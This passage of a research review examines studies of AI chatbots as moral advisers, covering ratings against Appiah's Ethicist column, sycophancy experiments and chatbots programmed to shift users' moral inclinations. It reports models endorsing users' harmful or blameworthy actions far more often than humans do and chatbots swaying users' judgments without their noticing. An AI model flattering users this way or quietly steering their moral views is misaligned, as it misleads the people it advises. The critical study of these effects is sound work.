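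The two comparisons with Appiah probably disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a tie or a slight lead for the language model would fit both sets of results. In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues again hid the source and found that people rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on the seven-point scale (d = 0.07). This difference could be due to chance, or it could reflect a real advantage of up to about a quarter of a point.

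Terwiesch seems to have found the AI explanations persuasive. In 2023 he and Meincke described themselves as big fans and regular readers of Appiah's column, but Terwiesch no longer reads it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026).

### Is it the style?

People might prefer a language model's moral advice because it is well written. A 2025 reply from Wright State University to Aharoni and colleagues makes this claim in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*.

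The original data provide some support for this. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, which gave GPT-4 about 25% more room to give reasons and sound thorough. Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the lengths exactly because they wanted GPT-4 to write much as it normally would. They also concede that style and content are hard to separate, since readers judge a message's quality partly by its wording.

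In their second study, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advice used more moral and more positive language than Appiah's. This could explain part of its higher ratings, but they concluded that it was not the only factor. Other features of style may also have affected the ratings, because two texts with equally many positive words can still differ in how clearly they are organized, how warmly they address the reader and how soon they get to the point.

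The Wharton study goes further by matching the answers' length and having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's manner. GPT-4's lead in the ratings then disappeared, as we would expect if style had produced the lead elsewhere. But the study also used an older model than GPT-4o, different dilemmas and fewer raters, so the comparison is only suggestive. The imitation was also imperfect. In the sample of his writing, Appiah cites Maimonides and a scholar of Jewish law on whether parents may disinherit a child for marrying outside the faith, while GPT-4's answer about the trust fund uses phrases such as "a chasm of mistrust" and "lurking in the shadows".

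Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, changed the style of AI answers directly. Qian works at Google DeepMind, and the other two are at universities in Geneva and Paris. They took answers to moral dilemmas by text-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3.5 family, and had text-davinci-003, from the same family, rewrite them. The rewrites had to keep the meaning, use simple language, stay under 120 characters and include the occasional spelling mistake. Raters had leaned towards the AI's original answers in the most emotional dilemmas, but they showed no preference after the rewriting.

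This result is weaker evidence for the style objection than it first appears, for two reasons. First, raters' original preference for text-davinci-002's answers was not statistically significant, so there may have been no preference for the rewriting to remove. Raters clearly preferred text-davinci-003's answers, but the researchers never rewrote those. Second, cutting an argument to 120 characters removes reasons as well as polish. Garcia and colleagues also found that length, typos and use of the first person mostly did not predict whether raters agreed with an answer, which counts against the simplest form of the objection.

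A better test would have a language model rewrite Appiah's advice in its own style without changing his recommendations or reasons, and have a skilled human editor rewrite the model's advice under the same constraint. If ratings depended on the style, the Wright State reply would be right. None of these studies ran this test. Style probably explains some of the preference, since models write fluently and most survey participants don't, but nobody has shown how much.

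Style may also be part of what makes advice good. Someone ashamed of hiding money from a spouse may find advice easier to use if it is kind and clear than if it is cold. But a model can write bad advice just as fluently. Terwiesch raised this concern in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, noting that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good.

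### When people know or suspect that it is AI

Unlike people who ask a chatbot for advice, the raters in the studies above did not know where the advice came from. Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source matters by randomly assigning 642 people to three conditions, using the same 20 dilemmas.

The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose between advice from a human expert and advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, picking the AI in 27.4% of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice, labeled with their true sources, and chose GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. The third group read the same advice without the labels and chose GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases.

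Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become much less averse to AI advice once they have seen how good it is. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is weak evidence for this, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, and the second said which of two texts was more useful. A person could find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still want to bring the next problem to a human. The researchers acknowledge that the change of wording may explain part of the rise. The groups were also made up of different people, so the study didn't measure anyone's trust both before and after they saw the advice, and we can't tell whether any gain in trust would last until the next dilemma.

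The comparison between the second and third groups is sound because only the labels differed. Naming the sources lowered GPT-4's figure by about 7 percentage points. People who knew the sources also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points more useful than GPT-4's, while people who didn't know rated the two about equally. Similarly, in the trolley experiments, naming ChatGPT as the source seemed to weaken the advice somewhat, but the advice kept most of its influence.

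In four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about unattended beach gear and one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice. In these cases, Appiah had said plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. This suggests that people value a clear verdict, but the researchers noticed the pattern only when they looked back over the dilemmas, so it needs a fresh test.

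Garcia and colleagues tested whether people could tell AI answers from human ones. They collected yes-or-no answers with short justifications to 60 scenarios, some moral and some not, from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Then 230 new participants read about 45 answers each, guessed whether a human or an AI had written them, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with text-davinci-002 and 71% with text-davinci-003.

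When the unedited answers from both models were combined, people agreed more with the human answers on everyday questions that weren't moral, such as when to buy a computer, and more with the AI answers on "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off the bridge in front of the trolley. Agreement didn't differ significantly on less personal dilemmas, such as the switch case. In all three kinds of scenario, people agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI (d = 0.67, 0.50 and 0.31 respectively). People who liked an AI's answer to a hard dilemma tended to think a human had written it.

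Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and compare it to the favouritism people show towards members of their own group. But the disagreement might come first, with raters concluding that a machine wrote an answer because they think it is heartless or silly. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Meincke and colleagues did randomize the labels, so their 7-point difference is better evidence that the source itself matters, and it suggests a rather modest effect.

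Raters may have preferred the AI answers to personal dilemmas because they agreed with the verdicts, even if the reasoning was no better. Garcia and colleagues counted agreement with the verdict as half of their measure. Most people reject the harmful act in these dilemmas, and text-davinci-003 rejected it more often than the human writers did. Both models are now several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues say their results need testing again with newer ones.

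### Is the average reader a good judge?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, told Scientific American that it seemed "wrongheaded" to trust the average judgment of casual crowd workers over Appiah's. A person reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. Participants in the Wharton study could read very quickly and still be counted, because Terwiesch and Meincke discarded only responses given in under 20 seconds, although the advice averaged more than 300 words.

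Marcus is right that a crowd has no special authority if the ratings are taken to measure who gives better moral advice. The objection is weaker if they are taken to measure whose advice the public finds convincing, because the public is then the right group to ask. Most people will also read a chatbot's answer about as casually as a survey participant does, or perhaps a little less casually when the problem is their own.

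A newspaper column is also a slightly unfair standard. Appiah writes for hundreds of thousands of readers who don't have the problem themselves and want to be interested as well as advised. He can't ask the letter writer anything before replying. Because the letters are anonymous, the researchers couldn't ask the people who sent them to rate the advice, so the raters had to imagine that the problem was theirs. Terwiesch and Meincke stress that they evaluated Appiah's column, not his ability to advise someone in person.

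Averaging ratings can also undervalue eccentric advice, as Terwiesch and Meincke explain. Suppose one piece of advice gets a 5 from every reader, while an eccentric one gets a 7 from half of them and a 1 from the rest. The first has a higher average, 5 against 4. But someone who can easily ignore bad advice may gain more from the second, which sometimes changes how a person sees the whole problem. Language models are likely to do well under averaging, because their developers train them on human feedback that favours agreeable answers over controversial ones. If so, a test that rewards broad appeal would partly measure how well this training worked.

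### What a test of moral competence would need

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that only seven used some form of Moral Turing Test. They consider the comparative version promising because it assesses the quality of reasoning, not just whether readers can spot a machine. But they think the field as a whole tests too little of what a moral adviser has to do.

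Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that nearly all studies give models prepackaged problems. For example, the man who wrote to *The Ethicist* about hiding a trust fund from his spouse had already recognized that his secret raised a moral question, chosen the relevant facts and left out the rest. In real life, he might ask a chatbot how to stop the trust's statements from arriving at the house. A good adviser would notice, without prompting, that he was deceiving his spouse. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity, and they compare testing a model on tidy cases to doing 99% of the work for it and grading the last 1%.

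A good adviser also knows when to ask for more information. For instance, it would matter whether the spouse had turned down an easier job to support the couple. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could detect when it needed more information. The studies with Appiah could not test this because both competitors had to answer the letter as written.

Models can instead be graded by how closely their moral judgments match those of ordinary people, and about three quarters of the reviewed papers compared verdicts with a reference of this kind. Models can look good or bad by this standard, depending on how the comparison is made. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but were clearly off in 52 of 60 situations.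 Snoswell and colleagues object to the standard itself because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so an average of their views is not a correct answer.

They propose asking whether a model is reasonable in the sense that we expect other people to be. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The biggest gap in the rating studies concerns the third requirement. A reader who saw only one of ChatGPT's contradictory answers to the trolley problem could not have noticed the inconsistency, and could have rated either answer as thoughtful and trustworthy.

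Snoswell and colleagues want to know whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict, because only then would those reasons help predict its advice in the next case. None of the 69 papers checked this. A reader can judge whether an explanation is appealing, but not whether the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

### Preferring advice and being changed by it

None of the rating studies measured a shift in moral judgment. Dillion and colleagues and Aharoni and colleagues asked people which assessments they agreed with, but someone who agrees with advice may have held the same view before reading it.

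Highly rated advice could shift readers' judgments only slightly. People tend to approve of arguments for what they already believe, so the most popular advice may be advice that agrees with its readers. Advice that changes someone's mind may be unwelcome at first. For example, a person who reads that they owe their brother an apology may rate the advice poorly and then call him to apologize.

The experiments that measured shifts give little reason to think that perceived expertise causes them. Participants in the trolley follow-up attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to an unnamed moral advisor, but ChatGPT swayed them nearly as much. Advice swayed people even when it came without reasons. In a donation experiment discussed later in this report, people preferred AI advisors but did not change what they gave. Perceived expertise might matter more for whom people consult. Someone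 who finds a chatbot wise is more likely to consult it again, and small influences could add up over repeated use, but ratings from a single session can't show whether this happens.

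## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

People who ask a chatbot a moral question tend to ask about their own conduct, such as whether they were wrong to leave a sibling off a guest list. They often lean toward an answer already, and the chatbot receives only their side of the story. Its agreement alone can shift their judgment.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and approve of its user. The main study of its effect on moral judgments is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often language models approve of what users did, and then ran three experiments on how that approval affects people.

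### How often models approve

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three sets of material:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human reply, usually a popular Reddit comment.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose top comment said that they were.
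- 6,560 statements describing a potentially harmful act, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the Reddit posts, the models only had to say whether the user was at fault. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies by whether they openly approved or disapproved of the user's action, and the researchers calculated

action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving + disapproving replies)

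On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, while the models averaged 87%, more than twice the human rate. The "49% more often than humans" in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points. The models cleared the user of wrongdoing in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time. When someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

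The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no open stance, which most replies did not. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full counts for the advice requests. Humans openly approved in 12% of all their replies and the models in 11% to 40%, so a couple of models approved about as rarely as people did. The models differed from humans more consistently in open disapproval, which appeared in 19% of human replies and no more than about 7% of any model's.

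The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts can also mislead, because the researchers selected posts that the top comment had condemned. Any second reader would sometimes disagree with that comment, so some gap was to be expected. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead, so the forum's harshness probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

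Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a broader objection in a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In a passage quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng points out that popular comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond in real relationships, where they also flatter each other. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider. It is still unknown whether friends would approve more or less often than strangers.

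### The experiments

In the first two experiments, US participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one, a man is at his brother's house for Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage, and tells his parents that his own wife is pregnant. He then tells his siblings, and his sister-in-law finds out. Half of the participants read a reply saying that he was not in the wrong and had been considerate. The other half read that he was in the wrong and had been inconsiderate.

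In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives. The researchers accepted only people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Each participant then chatted for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest a step such as apologizing unless the user asked about it.

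Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends by apologizing, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

| Conflict | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
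| Imagined, with the reply attributed to an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the named source made a detectable difference to these two judgments. For the live chat, Cohen's d, estimated from the confidence intervals, was about 0.6 for people's belief that they were right and about 0.25, a fairly small effect, for their willingness to make amends. Willingness, estimated from the reported percentages, averaged about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval, so even people whose chatbot had sided with them leaned slightly towards making amends.

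Participants with an imagined conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after reading a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The difference is large, but the researchers had asked participants to explain in the message why they were in the right or in the wrong, and they could copy an answer from the reply they had just read.

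### Did approval harden judgments, or did disapproval soften them?

As in the trolley experiments, everyone got advice one way or the other, and the researchers took no ratings beforehand, so it's unclear which kind of reply caused the one-point gap in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to design.

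In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, tried to design a neutral chatbot by using a second step to strip approving language from GPT-4o's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an approving chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate three-week experiment, people who talked to the approving chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who talked to the neutral one, but they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them.

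Blaming someone else and believing oneself right are different judgments, so these results don't refute the original finding, but they suggest that disapproval produced a good part of the gap. However, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Approval probably hardens judgments somewhat, but nobody has yet measured how much it hardens users' judgments of their own conduct.

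### Why users may not notice

People who change their answer after reading contrary advice can at least see that it changed, though the trolley participants underestimated even that influence. A chatbot that agrees with users can make them more confident without changing their answer, which leaves them no reversal to notice. For example, a woman who thinks she was probably right to leave her sister off the guest list may be sure of it an hour later and feel that she has simply thought the matter through.

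A user may not notice what the chatbot leaves out. In the live chats, the approving chatbot brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to the preprint. The wording of real models can also hide approval. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

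In written comments after the live chat, 7% of people who used the approving chatbot and 8% of those who used the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased. These similar rates are only weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, since so few mentioned the subject. Some people clearly can, since *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who complained that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

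Cheng and colleagues also found larger effects among people who thought the adviser was objective, and they conclude that seeming objective makes sycophancy more harmful. But people tend to find an adviser objective when they already agree with it. Participants who thought they were right would then rate the approving reply as more objective, and those who thought they were wrong would do the same for the disapproving reply. This would produce the same pattern even if seeming objective did not make the adviser more influential.

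Warning users that a chatbot may be too agreeable doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the approving chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, with a reduction of up to about d = 0.2 in how right people felt. Everyone talked to the approving chatbot, so the experiment doesn't test whether the original effect replicates.

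### People prefer the approving chatbot

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot for similar questions 13% higher when it approved of their behaviour. This preference is not surprising, since the disapproving chatbot treated their behaviour as morally unacceptable for eight rounds.

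Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one approving, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the approving chatbot 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training models on users' ratings may therefore make them more approving.

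### Lasting effects and real apologies

Cheng and colleagues report no follow-up, so we don't know whether the shifts lasted even a day. Right after the survey, they also told participants that the chatbot's stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgment. They were right to do this, but it means a later survey would have measured what remained after a correction, which ordinary users don't get.

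We also don't know whether anyone acted differently. The researchers measured intentions, and the participants' own conflicts were in the past, so some may have been settled long ago. The effect on willingness to make amends was about a third as large for real conflicts as for the imagined ones in the first experiment. People may be more willing to skip an apology in an imagined conflict than one they owe to someone they know.

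The experiment also did not establish who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants may have owed no apology, and for them the disapproving chatbot, rather than the approving one, would have distorted their judgment. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance affects how people see their own conduct, but not that approval made their judgments less accurate.

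### Do newer models do this less?

In the preprint's counts, GPT-5 openly approved of 4% of the harmful acts, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4o. But on ordinary advice requests, GPT-5 openly approved in 39% of replies, compared with 19% for GPT-4o.

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. After Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, its sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. The company tested this by having models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Choosing past failures could make a new model look better than it is, though continuing from them makes the test harder. Claude models did the grading. Anthropic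 says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

In another test, which needs no comparison with human replies, researchers describe the same conflict to a model from each side and check whether it clears both people of blame. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on four recent models and also measured how often the models validated users or softened criticism. The models were generally more sycophantic in their public apps than through the developer interfaces that most studies use. DeepSeek was an exception, clearing both sides in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82% through the developer interface. Some of these verdicts may be fair, since two people can fall out without either being at fault.

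*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models which judged an action wrong when evaluating it independently often left that judgment out when replying to the person who had done it. Researchers are now using the datasets from Cheng and colleagues to train models to side with users less. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the target for general advice is to approve of users' actions as often as the human replies did, so Meng's question about which humans to compare chatbots with now affects how developers might train them as well as how researchers grade them.

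## Chatbots programmed to argue from rules or from outcomes

A chatbot with fixed moral principles could push all its users in the same direction, whereas one that agrees with everyone pushes them in different directions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots with opposite principles, had people discuss moral dilemmas with them, and tested the same people again two weeks later.

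The researchers saw reasons to expect either result. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect a hidden motive, and a chatbot may seem to have none. But people tend to distrust algorithms on moral questions, and arguments from a machine without feelings might do little to change judgments that rest on emotion.

### Two chatbots, three waves

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers programmed one to reason from moral rules and the other from outcomes, and a separate study confirmed that each gave the intended kind of answer.

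In the first wave of the first study, participants judged on their own whether a harmful act was appropriate in each of 20 dilemmas. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with the chatbot and then judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

The analysis covers 124 people, 60 who used the rule-based chatbot and 64 who used the outcome-based one. They had 6,106 exchanges, about 49 per person, or two to three per dilemma. The trolley participants, by comparison, read one short answer from ChatGPT.

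### How process dissociation works

Someone who stops approving of pushing the stranger in the trolley problem may care more than before about the rule against killing, or less about the five people on the track, and the verdict alone can't show which. To separate these possibilities, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, which compares people's answers to two versions of each dilemma. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapted the method from memory research to moral dilemmas.

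*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one of Conway and Gawronski's pairs of dilemmas. In one version, a young mother carrying a child falls in front of a car that is going too fast to stop, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. A rule against harming people forbids swerving, but swerving would give the better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other version, a group of children stands in the old lady's place. Swerving would then break the rule and make the outcome worse, so both principles forbid it.

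Ten of the 20 dilemmas were of the conflicting type, and in the other ten both principles forbade the harmful act. The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they reject the act simply because it is harmful with probability D, and otherwise they accept it. Judging by outcomes leads to rejection only when both principles forbid the act, so

share rejected when both forbid = U + (1 − U) × D

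share rejected when they conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, the utilitarian inclination. Dividing the second line by (1 − U) gives D, the deontological inclination:

U = share rejected when both forbid − share rejected when they conflict

D = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts that both principles forbid and six of the ten on which the principles conflict. Then U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Another person rejects six of the ten acts in each set, which gives U = 0 and D = 0.6. An ordinary dilemma study uses only the conflicting cases, so it would give both people the same score, even though only the first shows any sign of considering outcomes.

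The method cannot estimate D for someone who judges entirely by outcomes. Such a person rejects all ten acts that both principles forbid and accepts all ten on which the principles conflict, so U = 1 and D = 0/0, which is undefined. D is estimated from the answers that outcomes don't determine, and this person gives none. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to exclude one person from their first study and four from their second.

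The scores are also unreliable for people whose answers nearly fit this pattern. If the wholly utilitarian person changes a single answer, D becomes either 0 or 1, depending on which set of dilemmas the answer belongs to. This may be why the standard deviation of the deontological scores rose from 0.77 to 1.14 among people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot but hardly changed in the other group.

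There is decent evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people an extra mental task lowered only U, and encouraging empathy raised only D. Ludwig and colleagues think the meaning of U is fairly well established but the meaning of D is less clear, since a high D could come from a gut aversion to causing harm or from conscious thought about moral rules.

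Neither score covers the whole of the moral theory it is named after. *To kill or not to kill*, a 2023 review of such measures, reports the criticism that dilemmas measure people's willingness to cause harm for a greater good but not their impartial concern for others, shown for example by giving most of one's income to charity. A chatbot could therefore raise someone's U score without making them more generous to strangers.

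People may also reject a harmful act because they doubt it would work. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that judgments about dilemmas can reflect real decisions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review co-written by Gawronski, reports rather mixed evidence on whether answers to trolley-style dilemmas predict moral behaviour.

### The shifts after two weeks

The table shows the average scores in the first study. They are standardized, so 0 is the average across all participants and waves.

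| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for, with no significant change in the other. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Both are large effects by Cohen's rule of thumb. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so retention was

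deontological: 0.53 / 0.90 ≈ 59%

utilitarian: 0.73 / 0.98 ≈ 74%

The deontological difference between the groups shrank by about two fifths, so Lyu and colleagues are generous when they write that the effects decayed only slightly. Their description fits the changes within each group better. The rule-based group kept 0.60 of its 0.83-point rise (72%), and the outcome-based group kept 0.68 of its 0.84 (81%). But changes within a group can include drift, so the comparison between groups is safer.

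These figures are also imprecise because they come from only 124 people. A rough 95% confidence interval for the deontological difference at two weeks runs from 0.17 to 0.89, so the lasting effect could be small or large.

The study gives no good reason to think that one inclination lasts longer than the other. Over the two weeks, the deontological scores fell by 0.23 points and the utilitarian scores by 0.16. The researchers also conclude that durability depends on the type of inclination, because only the deontological fall was statistically significant. But the two falls differ by only 0.07 points, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.27, estimated from the reported test statistics.

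### Did people internalize the arguments?

Lyu and colleagues say that the lasting effects suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". The retest is fair evidence against simple compliance, which should have faded once the chatbot was gone, but it doesn't show that participants had adopted a moral principle.

The main problem is that the last test used the same 20 dilemmas. A participant who had decided, after talking to the chatbot, that it was wrong to swerve into the old lady could remember that answer and give it again. The scores would then show a lasting shift even if the person would judge a new dilemma as they would have before talking to the chatbot.

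The researchers reply that two weeks is long enough to limit the influence of memory, and they cite three earlier persuasion studies, on fictional stories, product placement and marketing linked to good causes. People may well remember their decision about running over an old lady for longer than they remember a brand in a television programme.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas repeatedly, about a week apart, without any chatbot. They changed the characters' names after the first week to make the cases harder to remember. Ratings in the first two weeks correlated at 0.66, and on average 14% of participants switched sides of the scale on a given dilemma. Many people evidently don't just repeat last week's answer, which gives some support to Lyu and colleagues. But discussing a case over several exchanges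 before answering could make the answer easier to remember, and these participants had no such discussion.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results also help rule out random changes in people's answers as the explanation. The changes they saw generally didn't persist, and people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. Such random changes would not leave one group more deontological and the other more utilitarian for two weeks. The chatbots almost certainly caused much of the difference between the groups, whatever participants had retained by the end.

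A better test would use new dilemmas in the last wave, so that people could apply a principle but not repeat an answer they remembered. The dilemmas could be closer to ordinary life, as in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a Hong Kong experiment that also had a two-week follow-up.

The first study also lacked a comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the rise within each group could have come from thinking about the dilemmas for longer. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) found that people who thought about reasons before deciding gave more weight to moral norms, with no chatbot involved. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of (PsyPost, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

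Reflection may therefore have contributed to the rule-based group's higher deontological scores. The outcome-based group had as much opportunity to reflect and its deontological scores didn't rise, but its chatbot argued for the other side, which could have cancelled any effect of reflection.

Dropouts are a smaller worry. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 (21%) did not complete all three waves, and some of them may have left before they talked to a chatbot. The people who remained in the two groups had started with almost identical scores (d = 0.02 and 0.09), so the chatbots don't seem to have driven away people who disagreed with them from the start. They could still have driven away people who were harder to persuade.

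### From dilemmas to policies

In a second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether discussing dilemmas also affects people's views on public policy. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or a control group that judged the dilemmas alone.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot had a stronger utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and about the same deontological inclination. The rule-based chatbot raised the deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and lowered the utilitarian one by about as much (d = −0.75). Its effect on utilitarian inclination was small and not significant in the first study, but this result makes it doubtful that the chatbot changes only the deontological inclination.

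The control group makes it clearer that the chatbots caused the immediate shifts. But the control group had no conversation, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending extra time on each dilemma. The second study also had no follow-up.

After the dilemmas, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated how much they agreed with each one and how likely they would be to vote for it, on scales from 1 to 7. The policies included free choice on abortion, mandatory vaccination, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty, and the torture of terrorists during interrogation. The researchers had not set up the chatbots to discuss politics or argue for any policy.

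The analysis looked for indirect effects, in which a chatbot changes a moral inclination and the inclination in turn changes a policy view. The calculation is

indirect effect = chatbot's effect on the inclination × link between the inclination and the policy rating

The rule-based chatbot's indirect effect through deontological inclination was negative for every policy. It was significant for all 11 voting ratings and for every agreement rating except that for the death penalty. The largest effects on agreement were −0.52 points for abortion, −0.44 for vaccination and −0.43 for organ donation. The rest were between about −0.2 and −0.3.

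These numbers are only indirect evidence of influence. The rule-based chatbot raised the average deontological score by 0.63 compared with the control group, so the −0.52 for abortion implies that agreement was about 0.8 points lower for each additional point of deontological inclination. This link is only a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not people's inclinations.

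Religion could explain part of this link. Conway and Gawronski found that more religious people have stronger deontological inclinations, and religious Americans are also more likely to oppose abortion. The two scores would then be linked even if strengthening a person's deontological inclination didn't change their view of abortion. Multiplying the chatbot's real effect on deontological inclination by this link would still produce a negative number.

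A simpler test is to compare the groups' average support for each policy, which is a fair comparison because participants were randomly assigned. The paper's main text mainly covers the indirect effects, and the full analyses are in a supplement.

It is also odd that the effect went in the same direction for every policy. Abortion rights and gun restrictions appeal mostly to one side of American politics, while the death penalty appeals more to the other. A moral rule such as "never kill" might count against the death penalty, but it is hard to see why it would count against quarantines.

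Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that people with a stronger deontological inclination worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good. Supporting a new policy means taking responsibility for a change, so these people would prefer to leave things as they are.

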